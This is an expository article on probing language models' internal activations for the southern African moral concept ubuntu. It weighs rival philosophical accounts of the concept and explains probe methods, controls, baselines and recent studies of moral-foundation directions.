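# Probing language models for culturally specific moral concepts

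## The question, and what can be read inside a language model

Probing studies a language model by examining the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable values, and its developers train it to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers took up probing in the mid-2010s, mostly to study grammar. They tested whether they could recover information such as a word's syntactic category or the length of a sentence from the network's internal state alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say this work flourished from 2016 to 2019. They add that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

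Researchers now ask similar questions about morality. Some moral concepts are culturally specific, meaning that one community has a settled word and practice for them while others lack them or only approximate them. Many are also minority concepts, which appear less often in a model's training text than the concepts they resemble. A model might represent such a concept separately, or it might treat the concept's name as an unfamiliar word for a more common related concept. Its answers could look much the same either way.

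### Ubuntu and its rival accounts

Ubuntu is a good test case, partly because the people who know it best disagree about it. The word belongs to the Nguni languages of southern Africa, such as Zulu and Xhosa. English writers often translate it as "humanness" and explain it with the proverb *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". Desmond Tutu, the archbishop who chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission after apartheid, explained it as high praise for people who are generous, hospitable and compassionate, and whose humanity depends on other people's. The drafters of South Africa's Interim Constitution of 1993 wrote of "a need for ubuntu" without defining it, and the word does not appear in the final constitution of 1996.

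Gade (2013), in *Ubuntu and Restorative Justice*, found 31 texts from before 1950 that contain the word *ubuntu*, the oldest from 1846. In these texts, the word seems to mean a human quality, with glosses such as "human nature" and "good moral disposition". Writers began to call ubuntu a philosophy or an ethic only in the second half of the twentieth century, and a worldview in the 1990s. The proverb, which some writers now give as the literal meaning of ubuntu, first appears with the word in a text from 1992. Gade searched with Google Books and treats his dates as provisional.

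He also collected answers from South Africans of African descent, in interviews and in print, and sorted them into two clusters. Some people described ubuntu as a moral quality of a person, while others described it as a philosophy, ethic or worldview according to which persons are interconnected. People also differed over who counts as a person. Some included every human being, others only black people, and others only those who behave in a morally acceptable way.

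In "Toward an African Moral Theory" (2007; revised in Ukpokolo's collection *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy*, 2017), the philosopher Thaddeus Metz looked for one principle of right action and tested candidates against twelve moral judgments. He thinks Africans and Westerners share six of them, such as that it is wrong to break a promise for marginal gain. He thinks the other six are more common in sub-Saharan Africa, including that it is wrong to make policy despite dissent when one could seek consensus, and wrong to make retribution the central aim of criminal justice.

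He compared six readings of ubuntu. On these readings, a right act:

- respects human dignity;
- promotes other people's well-being;
- promotes their well-being without violating rights;
- realises one's own nature through community;
- stands in solidarity with groups whose survival is under threat;
- produces harmony.

Metz chose harmony and defined it as having two parts, shared identity and good-will. People share an identity when they think of themselves as a "we", the others in the group include them in it, and they coordinate their efforts towards common ends. They have good-will when they wish one another well and act for one another's sake. On this view, an act is right insofar as it promotes shared identity grounded on good-will, and wrong insofar as it fails to do so and tends to encourage division and ill-will. Metz thinks the principle still needs restrictions to forbid creating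 discord now for the sake of more harmony later.

Metz makes clear that this is a reconstruction of what people who hold those judgments ought to accept, not a report of what they believe. In *Ethical Methodology in Metz's Theory of Ubuntu*, Futter objects that if ubuntu is a virtue, the method distorts it and cannot determine whether the word refers to one basic virtue among several, the single most basic one, or virtue as such.

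The South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose, by contrast, begins with being. In *The meaning of sharing under marketised education* (2023), he splits the word "ubuntu" into *ubu-*, being in general, and *-ntu*, the point at which being takes a concrete form. He treats the two together as the basic category of being and knowledge among Bantu-speaking peoples, and as the source of ethics. In *Better see than look at Ramose* (2022), he separates this philosophical concept, which he spells "ubu-ntu", from the everyday "ubuntu".

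Ramose also dislikes how public life has changed the word. In an interview with Graness (2026) in *Ubuntu Beyond the Canon*, he argued that South Africa's transition had largely reduced ubuntu to a list of generic human virtues. Praeg (2014) argues more bluntly in *From uBuntu to Ubuntu* that the public version mostly works as shorthand for "being nice". If they are right, much of the English text on ubuntu that a model might learn from already blurs the concept with related ones.

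Maris, in *Philosophical racism and ubuntu*, calls ubuntu an essentially contested concept. He points out that philosophers have built African nationalism, communitarianism and liberalism on it, while one of them, Matolino, considers it moribund. Anyone looking for ubuntu in a model has to label example texts as showing it or not, and the labels will follow one account or another even though the dispute is unsettled. Metz's account is the easiest to turn into labels because it states conditions that a short scenario can meet or fail, but that is not evidence that he is right about the concept. Ramose, in a chapter of the same volume as Praeg's essay, calls ubuntu "a lived and living philosophy" and doubts that one may treat it as an ahistorical thought experiment. On his view, a set of invented scenarios captures at most part of it.

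### Compassion, reciprocity and loyalty to the group

Compassion, meaning concern for someone who suffers and the wish to help, is the most obvious concept to confuse with ubuntu. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hunhu/Ubuntu in the Traditional Thought of Southern Africa* lists compassion and empathy among ten characteristic qualities of ubuntu. On Metz's account, people can show compassion without ubuntu if they help each other without belonging together. He imagines two strangers in separate rooms who cannot communicate. Each keeps pressing a button that benefits the other, out of care for the other. They have good-will but no sense of being a "we", so they have only one of the two parts of harmony.

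The sources also support reading ubuntu as reciprocity, which means treating others as they treat you or as you would want them to treat you. Dumisa Ntsebeza, a commissioner on the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, told Gade that ubuntu includes doing to others what you would like done to yourself. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu also leans towards this Golden Rule in his account of African morality. But Metz quotes a saying that if you own two cows and the milk of one is enough for you, ubuntu expects you to give the other's milk to people worse off. They don't have to give anything back, so the saying separates ubuntu from exchange quite well. It separates ubuntu less well from the Golden Rule, because the owner might give the milk by imagining himself without a cow.

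Ubuntu also resembles loyalty to the group. The encyclopedia article puts the community's interests ahead of the individual's, but reports that Michael Onyebuchi Eze, another philosopher of ubuntu, denies that either comes first. Shared identity by itself looks very much like loyalty, but Metz argues that it cannot be the whole of ubuntu, because the members of the party that enforced apartheid had a strong common sense of self. Hospitality to outsiders also suggests that ubuntu is more than group loyalty. Among the Korekore-Nyombwe people of northern Zimbabwe, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hosts gave strangers water before the strangers asked for directions.

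These contrasts depend on which account of a concept we start from. If ubuntu means a good disposition, as it did for some of Gade's nineteenth-century sources, it differs little from kindness, and we shouldn't fault a model for failing to separate the two.

The three related concepts are close to categories that many researchers use to label moral text. Moral Foundations Theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. Compassion falls under care, reciprocity falls largely under fairness, and loyalty is its own foundation, but ubuntu has no foundation of its own. A study that uses only these labels will therefore place an ubuntu scenario under one or more of them, however the model represents it internally.

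### Why the model's answers do not settle the matter

If you ask a current chatbot what ubuntu means, it will very likely give the proverb and something close to Tutu's gloss. Both are all over the web and in the books that models learn from, so a model can repeat them just by having learned that text. Applying the concept to a case in which nobody mentions it is a different task. A model could sort such cases by compassion and still get most of them right, because most acts that show ubuntu, such as giving water to a stranger, are also compassionate.

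Better questions help, and cases like the two buttons, where ubuntu and a related concept lead to different verdicts, are easy to write. If a model kept getting them right across many wordings, that would be good reason to think that something inside it distinguishes the concepts. A wrong answer is harder to interpret. The model may carry no separate information about ubuntu, it may carry that information in its middle layers but not use it later, or the phrasing of the question may have influenced the answer.

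Right answers can also mislead, because the model may be relying on a surface cue, a feature of wording such as a Zulu name or a village setting that appears alongside the concept in the test texts. The word "Ubuntu" is itself a poor guide, since it has also been the name of a Linux operating system since 2004, and many web pages that contain it are about software. Name-free scenarios are therefore useful, because they illustrate the concept without naming it or the culture.

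In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 90 papers on culture in language models, published between 2020 and 2024. Almost all of the researchers had judged models by their responses alone, and the reviewers came across no study of culture that examined internal states. Researchers have since begun to examine them, but mostly to study broad moral categories, national values or cultural facts. Very little of this work concerns a single concept like ubuntu.

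### Activations and directions

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An uncommon word may take several tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each layer uses the lists to compute an update for each token and adds it to that token's list. This running list is called the residual stream. Layers also move information between tokens, so the list at the last word of a scenario can reflect the whole scenario. After the final layer, the model converts the list into a probability for each possible next token.

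An activation is the list of numbers at a given layer for a given piece of text. With *d* numbers in the list, one can treat it as a vector, an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions, where *d* is commonly several thousand. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

Dividing by the two lengths gives the cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions agree and ignores how long the arrows are:

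cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Unlike in two dimensions, two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 between a direction for ubuntu and one for compassion would therefore be far above chance, but most of each direction would still be unshared. The similarity might also come only from a similar writing style in the two sets of texts.

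Talk of "a direction for ubuntu" relies on the linear representation hypothesis, one of the core hypotheses that Barez and colleagues discuss. According to it, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A simple estimate of a concept direction is the average activation over texts with the concept minus the average over matched texts without it:

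v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without the concept)

The hypothesis holds well enough to be useful, but not everywhere. For instance, some models represent the days of the week as a circle, which requires at least two directions.

Ubuntu may also be hard to capture with a single direction. Suppose Metz is right that harmony combines shared identity and good-will. Suppose also that a model has perpendicular directions for the two. Adding these directions at equal length gives a candidate direction for harmony, with a cosine of about 0.71 to each. So a high cosine with both loyalty and compassion would not prove that the model had confused ubuntu with either. But the sum is a poor stand-in for harmony, because a text with a lot of good-will and no shared identity could score as high as a text with a moderate amount of both.

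Once researchers have a direction they can intervene on it. Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h' = h + a v

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the concept direction, and *a* is a number that sets the strength. A negative *a* pushes the activation away from the concept. Erasure removes the information in the activations that a classifier uses to detect the concept. Activation patching replaces activations from one text with those from another to see how the output changes.

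Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts without labelling texts first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each of the language model's activations from a few features out of a large set. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and try to work out what it represents. By mid-2024 they had done this on models with billions of parameters. Barez and colleagues list several problems with the method, including features that split or absorb one another and features that change from one training run to the next. The method may also miss rare concepts, because the autoencoder is trained to keep its average error low and a feature for a rare concept reduces that error very little. Failing to find an ubuntu feature would therefore be weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

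### Decodable, distinct, used

With these tools, "does the model have the concept of ubuntu?" divides into three questions that researchers can test separately.

The concept is decodable if a linear probe can identify which scenarios show ubuntu even though the concept's name does not appear in them. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations while the model itself stays unchanged.

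A probe that separates ubuntu scenarios from stories about fixing a fence may be detecting only kindness. To test whether a model represents ubuntu as a distinct concept, we have to compare ubuntu scenarios separately with scenarios about compassion, reciprocity and loyalty, because the model could distinguish ubuntu from two of these but not the third.

A successful probe cannot show that a model uses the information the probe finds, because researchers have found information in activations that plays no part in the output. Testing for use requires changing the information and checking whether the output changes. Suppose a model's verdict is that the owner of two cows should share the milk, and the verdict stays the same after an experimenter erases the direction the probe found for ubuntu. The model may have relied on the concept of compassion instead, or the erasure may have missed a second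 copy of the information about ubuntu.

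## Training a linear probe for one concept, and the controls it needs

To test whether ubuntu is decodable, a researcher trains a simple classifier to distinguish a model's activations on texts that show it from those on texts that do not. Fitting the classifier is quick. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral foundations on three language models using a single laptop. Writing suitable texts takes much longer, and most problems arise at that stage.

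### From texts to a direction

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built probes for four abstract concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They defined each concept and collected 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg, a free library of e-books. They then had a language model write two new texts that imitated the structure of a passage, one with the concept and one without it. In one pair for ambition, Jake aims for a million followers in the first sentence, and Sarah simply wants her followers to see something in the second. Because the two sentences have the same structure, a probe can't use structure to predict the label.

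The researcher runs each text through the model and records the activations at every layer. A text of forty tokens produces forty lists of numbers per layer, but the probe takes only one list as input. The researcher can use the last token's list, which may reflect everything before it, or average the lists over all tokens.

Using the last token and averaging over tokens both have drawbacks. The last token's activations are sensitive to how a text happens to end. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) recorded activations at the last word of true and false statements, and those ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether or not they were true. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), which looked for a pain direction in 25 models, avoided this problem by ending every text with "I feel:". Averaging weakens the signal if a concept becomes clear only late in a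 story, so *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) averaged from the fiftieth token onwards. In an ubuntu scenario the reason for an act may come in the final clause, so it makes sense to try both methods.

The usual probe is a logistic regression, which converts an activation *h* into a probability *p* that the text shows the concept:

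p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and *b* is a constant. To fit the probe, the researcher adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is near 1 for texts labelled as showing the concept and near 0 for the others, then measures accuracy on texts not used in the fitting. The probe switches from "no" to "yes" where w · h + b = 0. This boundary is a line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more, and *w* is perpendicular to it. Researchers scale *w* to length 1 and take it as the concept direction.

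They repeat this at every layer because they do not know in advance where the concept will be easiest to decode. In Llama-3-8B, Abdelwahab and colleagues got results close to guessing before the first layer, where the last token's list reflects only that token. Their results were well above guessing at every later layer.

The simpler alternative is the difference in means, which subtracts one average activation from the other and needs no fitting. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when the texts are paired, the subtraction cancels whatever the two texts in a pair share.

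### A worked example in two dimensions

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose that activations have only two numbers, that ubuntu in a story adds (2, 0) to them, and that compassion adds (3, 3). Four stories then have these activations:

| Story | Activation |
|---|---|
| Neither concept | (0, 0) |
| Compassion only | (3, 3) |
| Ubuntu only | (2, 0) |
| Both | (5, 3) |

The two stories with ubuntu have a mean of (3.5, 1.5) and the two without it have a mean of (1.5, 1.5). The difference, (2, 0), is exactly the shift that ubuntu causes, but this direction classifies the stories badly. A story's score along it depends only on the story's first number, which is 0 or 3 without ubuntu and 2 or 5 with it. No cut-off separates the two groups, and a cut-off of 2.5, halfway between the means, misclassifies two of the four stories.

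Logistic regression converges to the direction (1, −1). Along it, both stories without ubuntu score 0 and both with it score 2. For example, with w = (4, −4) and b = −4, the probe assigns them probabilities of about 0.02 and 0.98. Because (1, −1) is perpendicular to (3, 3), the amount of compassion in a story doesn't affect the score, and the probe makes no mistakes. But the cosine between (1, −1) and the shift that ubuntu causes is only 0.71.

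Marks and Tegmark use a case like this to argue that the difference in means is often a better estimate of a concept's direction, even when it is a worse classifier. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) draws the same distinction between a direction that separates two groups and a direction along which moving an activation would turn one case into the other.

The gap can be much larger in real models. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would obey the developer or the user when their instructions conflicted. At their best layers, the difference in means was right 81% of the time, logistic regression 92%, and a version of the difference in means that corrects for correlated variation 97%. The average cosines between the three directions, ignoring sign, ranged from 0.02 to 0.30. A cosine between "the ubuntu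 direction" and "the compassion direction" therefore means little unless the method is also reported, and both directions should come from the same method.

### How the contrast shapes the probe

The same four stories show how much the probe depends on the choice of texts without the concept. Suppose every ubuntu story in the training set is also compassionate, as most natural examples are, and the researcher contrasts them with neutral stories. The probe then has to separate (5, 3) from (0, 0), and both methods give the direction (5, 3), which has a cosine of 0.97 with compassion and 0.86 with ubuntu. On this direction the neutral story scores 0 and the training example scores 34, so a halfway cut-off is 17. The probe therefore labels the story with only compassion as ubuntu, because it scores 24, and misses the story with only ubuntu, which scores 10. If the researcher instead contrasts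 (5, 3) with the compassionate story at (3, 3), the difference is again (2, 0), the ubuntu direction.

Reblitz-Richardson paired each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. This is a reasonable way to study broad moral foundations, but a probe for ubuntu trained on such pairs would mostly detect moral content in general.

Tagliabue and colleagues designed their texts to avoid this problem. They contrasted painful situations with neutral text and with four controls that each share something with pain: fear, negative emotion, bad events in the world and bodily sensations that do not hurt. Their pain direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with fear, but they had subtracted the average of all five controls, including the fear sentences, which removes much of the overlap. When they built both directions against neutral text alone, the cosine rose to 0.58. The higher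 figure includes what pain and fear share as unpleasant states, and the lower one describes what is left after most of that is removed. Reporting only one such figure for ubuntu and compassion could make the concepts look almost unrelated or closely related, depending on which was chosen.

Pooling the controls can also hide a failure on one related concept. Suppose half of the test stories show ubuntu and the rest are split evenly between compassion, reciprocity and loyalty. A probe that labels every compassion story as ubuntu, but makes no other mistakes, still has 83% accuracy.

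Success on all three contrasts may not show that a probe detects ubuntu, which on Metz's account combines shared identity with good-will. One probe could separate ubuntu from compassion by detecting shared identity, and another could separate it from loyalty by detecting good-will, without either using information about how the two fit together. One remedy is to fit a single probe and test it on stories that contain both parts but direct them at different people, such as one about a devoted member of a close-knit club who anonymously sends money to strangers abroad. A probe that only adds up the two parts would classify this story as ubuntu, even though on Metz's account the club member and the strangers have no shared identity.

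A passage about a concept's opposite still involves the concept, as *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) points out, so it is a poor example of text without the concept. For instance, a story about a man who hoards water while his neighbours go thirsty is about a failure of ubuntu. A probe that separates it from a story about sharing may detect only good and bad behaviour. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on statements together with their opposites, such as "larger than" together with "smaller than", worked better on new kinds of statement, but each of their sets contained both true and false statements, so neither set served as the false examples.

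### Removing the name is not enough

Leaving the word "ubuntu" out of the scenarios stops a probe from relying on it, but does not remove the other vocabulary that usually comes with the concept.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, showed how much vocabulary alone can reveal. He used stories about twelve emotions, written by a language model told never to name the emotion or use a synonym. He represented each story as the average of its words' static vectors. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Computing this average requires no language model and ignores word order. The averages distinguished each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is guessing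 and 1 is perfect.

Name-free ubuntu stories could easily have the same weakness if they are full of elders, neighbours and wells. A researcher can measure it by training simple classifiers on the same texts without using the language model's layers. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tested whether models carry information about who wrote a text, used four such baselines:

- counts of short letter sequences, which capture spelling;
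- counts of words and word pairs;
- fourteen surface statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation;
- the average of the token lists before the first layer.

A probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to the best baseline. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that a classifier given only the type, style and arrangement of the conflicting instructions was right 80% of the time. Their best probe reached 97%, which is 47 points above chance but only 17 points above that classifier.

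A strong baseline does not prove that the model lacks the concept. People also use words associated with ubuntu as evidence of ubuntu, and a model could represent both the words and the concept. Besides accuracy, researchers can compare how similar the probe directions are across differently worded datasets. Tagliabue and colleagues found that averaged static word vectors also separated pain from the controls, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. They had two versions of their dataset, one written with rigid templates and one in freer language. The pain directions from the two versions were much more similar in the language models, with an average cosine of 0.61, than in the word vectors, where it was only 0.14 to 0.30.

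An even better control uses texts in which word choice doesn't reveal the concept. Sofroniew and colleagues kept a message about taking Tylenol for back pain the same except for the dose, which they changed from safe to dangerous, and the activation along their emotion directions changed with it. A similar control for moral reasons uses pairs of sentences with exactly the same words in a different order: "He helped them because they were his people, not because they were in need" describes loyalty, while "He helped them because they were in need, not because they were his people" is closer to compassion. Any method that only counts or averages words must treat the two alike. A set of such pairs for ubuntu would be hard to write, but a few dozen would be more useful than thousands of loosely matched stories.

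### New settings and random labels

If a researcher splits the texts at random, stories from the same template end up in both the training and test sets, so the probe can succeed by recognising the template. The remedy is to hold out whole groups of stories, for example by training on stories about food and water and testing on stories about funerals, quarrels and work. A second writer should also paraphrase the test stories, because Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan found that paraphrase can undermine moral probes. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful requests were over 98% accurate on familiar data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on new datasets.

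Random labels provide another kind of check. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned that a probe might do the work itself instead of revealing what the activations contain. When they probed for parts of speech, they also built a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which word has which label. They defined selectivity as:

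selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so memorisation could explain most of its accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind selectivity, that activations hold no information about the control labels. Activations encode each word's identity, which determines its random label. Selectivity can even be negative, as it was for two measures of sentence structure in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), because word identity was easier to decode than the structure. Negative selectivity therefore doesn't show that the activations lack the information being probed for.

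A whole scenario also has no single word to give a random label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more adaptable version of the control, built around whatever cue the researcher suspects. In that paper, the suspected cue was an activation's position in the model's written reasoning. One control gave all activations at a given position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for another, so they detected more than position.

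For ubuntu, the suspected cue might be the setting. A researcher could give all stories set at wells one random label and all stories set at funerals another, then measure how well a probe learns these labels. Shuffling the real labels within each setting would then show whether the probe can distinguish ubuntu from compassion when both stories take place at a well. The random-label control only works if the same settings appear in training and testing. If whole settings are held out, the probe can't learn their random labels from the training data, so the control is of little use. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes a similar argument for skipping control tasks when the training and test sets share no words.

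Many papers use a cruder control and shuffle all the training labels. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), this reduced a probe's accuracy on a three-way task from 75% to 34%, about chance. Shuffling helps catch mistakes such as test texts leaking into the training set. But it can't rule out surface cues, because a probe that relied entirely on Zulu names would also drop to chance once the labels were shuffled.

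### Why small datasets are so easy to separate

Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on 64 texts, 32 moral and 32 neutral. In the smaller models each activation had 2,048 numbers, so a probe had 2,049 adjustable values, counting the constant. With so few texts, any labels, even random ones, would almost certainly have been separable. If a coin toss gives each text a target of +1 or −1, requiring w · h + b to equal that target produces 64 linear equations with 2,049 unknowns. These have a solution for every possible set of targets unless the activations line up in a special way, for example if two texts with different labels have identical activations. Even with 4,098 texts, half of all possible labellings are separable for points in general position.

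Perfect accuracy on the training texts is therefore not evidence that a probe has found the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, saw this in a network that classifies images. With 100 training images per object, all 148 objects they tried were perfectly separable. They then collected images that a probe had wrongly accepted, such as pictures without a horse that were classified as horses, and trained a second probe with these as its positive examples. Although the object never appeared in their training images, these second probes detected it in new images 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

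The same test would suit ubuntu well. A researcher could collect the compassion stories that an ubuntu probe misclassifies as ubuntu, train a second probe to detect those stories, and see how well it identifies real ubuntu stories. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, the first was probably relying on compassion.

With so few texts, the direction may also be unstable. Reblitz-Richardson checked this by resampling the training pairs with replacement 200 times, refitting the probe on each sample, and comparing the new directions with the original. He took an average cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of stability. This check is worth doing, but a surface cue found in all the texts would also produce a stable direction.

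Small test sets are just as much of a problem. Reblitz-Richardson had 16 test texts per foundation. A probe that gets 14 of 16 right has an accuracy of 87.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 97%, so the probe could be mediocre or excellent. With 140 of 160 right, the interval would shrink to 81% to 92%. These intervals assume that the texts are independent, which paired stories from shared templates are not.

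Choosing the best layer after looking at the test results makes a high score by chance more likely. A probe that only guesses gets at least 12 of 16 test items right about 4% of the time. If a model has 16 layers with independent results, the chance that at least one does this well is about 47%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 4%. Tagliabue and colleagues avoided this by using separate texts to choose the layer and to score it. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the trend across layers as well as the peak, and repeating the analysis with different random splits of the data.

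### Who writes and labels the texts

Probing needs many texts, so researchers increasingly have language models write them. Reblitz-Richardson used 240 pairs of texts about the moral foundations. Claude had expanded hand-written examples into 1,200 candidate pairs, and automatic checks, including another model's judgments, helped to narrow these down. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model under study write stories about emotions, because they wanted text that reflected what the model itself associates with each emotion. They read a sample of the stories to check them.

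Having the probed model write the stories is fairly safe for sadness, which is described often in training data and which almost any reader can recognise. For a minority concept, it is circular. A model that treats ubuntu as compassion in a village will write compassionate stories set in villages. If the compassion stories used for contrast are set in cities, a probe will separate the two sets by their setting, and the researcher may conclude that the model represents ubuntu distinctly. If all the stories are set in villages, the probe will fail, and the researcher may conclude that the model lacks the concept, even though the stories never contained it. Using a different model to write the stories may not help much, because it probably learned from similar text.

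People who know the concept from their own lives should therefore write at least the seed examples and the test set. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite anthropologists' distinction between thin descriptions, which record what people do as an outsider sees it, and thick descriptions, which include people's own explanations of why they do it. "She gave the visitor water" is a thin description that fits ubuntu, compassion and good manners equally well. Her explanation would help distinguish them, so writers should supply one with each scenario, even if the text given to the model omits part of it.

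Labelling is easier, since a model can do most of it if people check its work. Abdelwahab and colleagues revised their instructions to the labelling model until it agreed with human labels more than 90% of the time on at least 360 texts. But this check assumes that people agree on the right labels, and the people Gade interviewed disagreed about what ubuntu is and who it extends to. Some of them would count a story about generosity towards a man who has robbed his neighbours as ubuntu, and others would not.

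When labellers disagree about a text, one common response is to drop it. *Geometric Evolution Maps* kept pairs only when several independent models agreed on the label. This makes the labels cleaner, but for ubuntu it would leave mostly the easy cases, where the concept looks most like kindness. It seems better to keep every person's labels and fit a separate probe to each set. If two labellers agree on 85% of the stories and a probe matches one of them on 95% of new stories, the probe has learned something specific to that person's understanding of ubuntu, or a cue that only that person relied on. Fitting the extra probes takes little compute because they all use the same activations.

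## What probes have found about distinctions between moral categories

Three studies from 2026 used probes to examine whether language models distinguish between kinds of moral concern. They tested broad categories such as care, loyalty and duty, but no minority concepts. They are still useful precedents for work on ubuntu, because a model that can't distinguish care from loyalty is unlikely to have a distinct representation of a concept that resembles both.

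### One moral direction or several

The three models that Reblitz-Richardson probed belong to the OLMo family, which the research institute Ai2 publishes openly. In the two smaller ones, every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, but on such small test sets this means little. He was more interested in the angles between the six directions, one for each moral foundation, and described three patterns they could form:

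- In a collapse, all six directions are nearly the same, so the model registers that a text is moral but not in what way.
- In isolation, the directions are perpendicular, so the model separates the foundations but represents nothing that they have in common.
- In integration, the directions are clearly different but share a component.

He found integration. At layer 7 of the smallest model, the cosines averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. The averages were similar in the other two models.

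To give the average of 0.26 a comparison, he built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their directions had an average cosine of only 0.013. In both sets, each text had its own matched neutral text. When he instead contrasted the non-moral concepts with one shared set of 40 neutral statements, the average rose to 0.53, because subtracting the same neutral average from every concept gives all the directions a common component. A cosine of 0.5 between ubuntu and compassion could therefore come entirely from using the same neutral stories for both.

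The comparison is good evidence that the six foundations share something that tense and topic do not. It doesn't show that what they share is morality, because moral sentences are also more emotional than their neutral counterparts, and only one of the six non-moral concepts involves feeling. A better control would use several kinds of emotional text with no moral content, such as grief after a natural death or fear of heights. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that he did not run such a control.

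He also measured effective dimensionality, the number of independent axes needed to account for at least 90% of the variation among the six directions. He subtracted the average of the six directions from each, then found the perpendicular axes that capture the most variation in what is left. The result was 5 at every layer, which he takes as ruling out a collapse.

But 5 is the highest possible value for six directions after this subtraction, and six random directions also give 5. The measure can't rule out a near-collapse, so the evidence against one is the low cosines. If the six directions all had a cosine of 0.95 with one another and differed only in small, unrelated ways, subtracting the average would remove nearly everything they share. The small differences would then spread evenly over five axes, with 20% of the variation on each, so it would take all five to reach 90%.

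Ai2 also publishes versions of the smallest model saved during training, so he could track how the directions formed. Their average cosine rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000, while accuracy stayed between 96% and 98%. So the directions kept moving apart after accuracy had levelled off. A rare concept would be worth tracking in the same way, since it might at first share a direction with the common concept it resembles and separate only later, if at all.

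### Which categories lie close together

Moral Foundations Theory groups care, fairness and liberty as "individualising" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether directions for foundations in the same group were more similar than directions for foundations in different groups. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the smallest model, the p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, and the predicted split never ranked above fourth of the ten. These results provide no evidence for the grouping, but they can't exclude a small effect. The most regular pattern was that care and sanctity fell into the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers.

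*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other half were the same models after further training to follow instructions. The researchers started from psychologists' standard set of one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. They expanded it to about 200 scenes for each of five foundations and added a control category of scenes that break a convention without being immoral. Each foundation's direction was the difference in means between its scenes and the control scenes.

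They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. The test is demanding because the posts differ from the scenes in length, style and subject, and none were used to find the directions.

The results are weaker than Yu and colleagues' description of "highly separable linear axes" suggests. Across the seven base models, the median AUC for distinguishing a foundation's posts from non-moral ones ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, only a little better than guessing. Yu and colleagues measured this at the layer where each foundation separated best, which they chose using the same posts. In a third of the layers of the smaller Llama base model, the directions pointed the wrong way, so moral posts typically scored below non-moral ones. Instruction training reduced this to 4% of layers.

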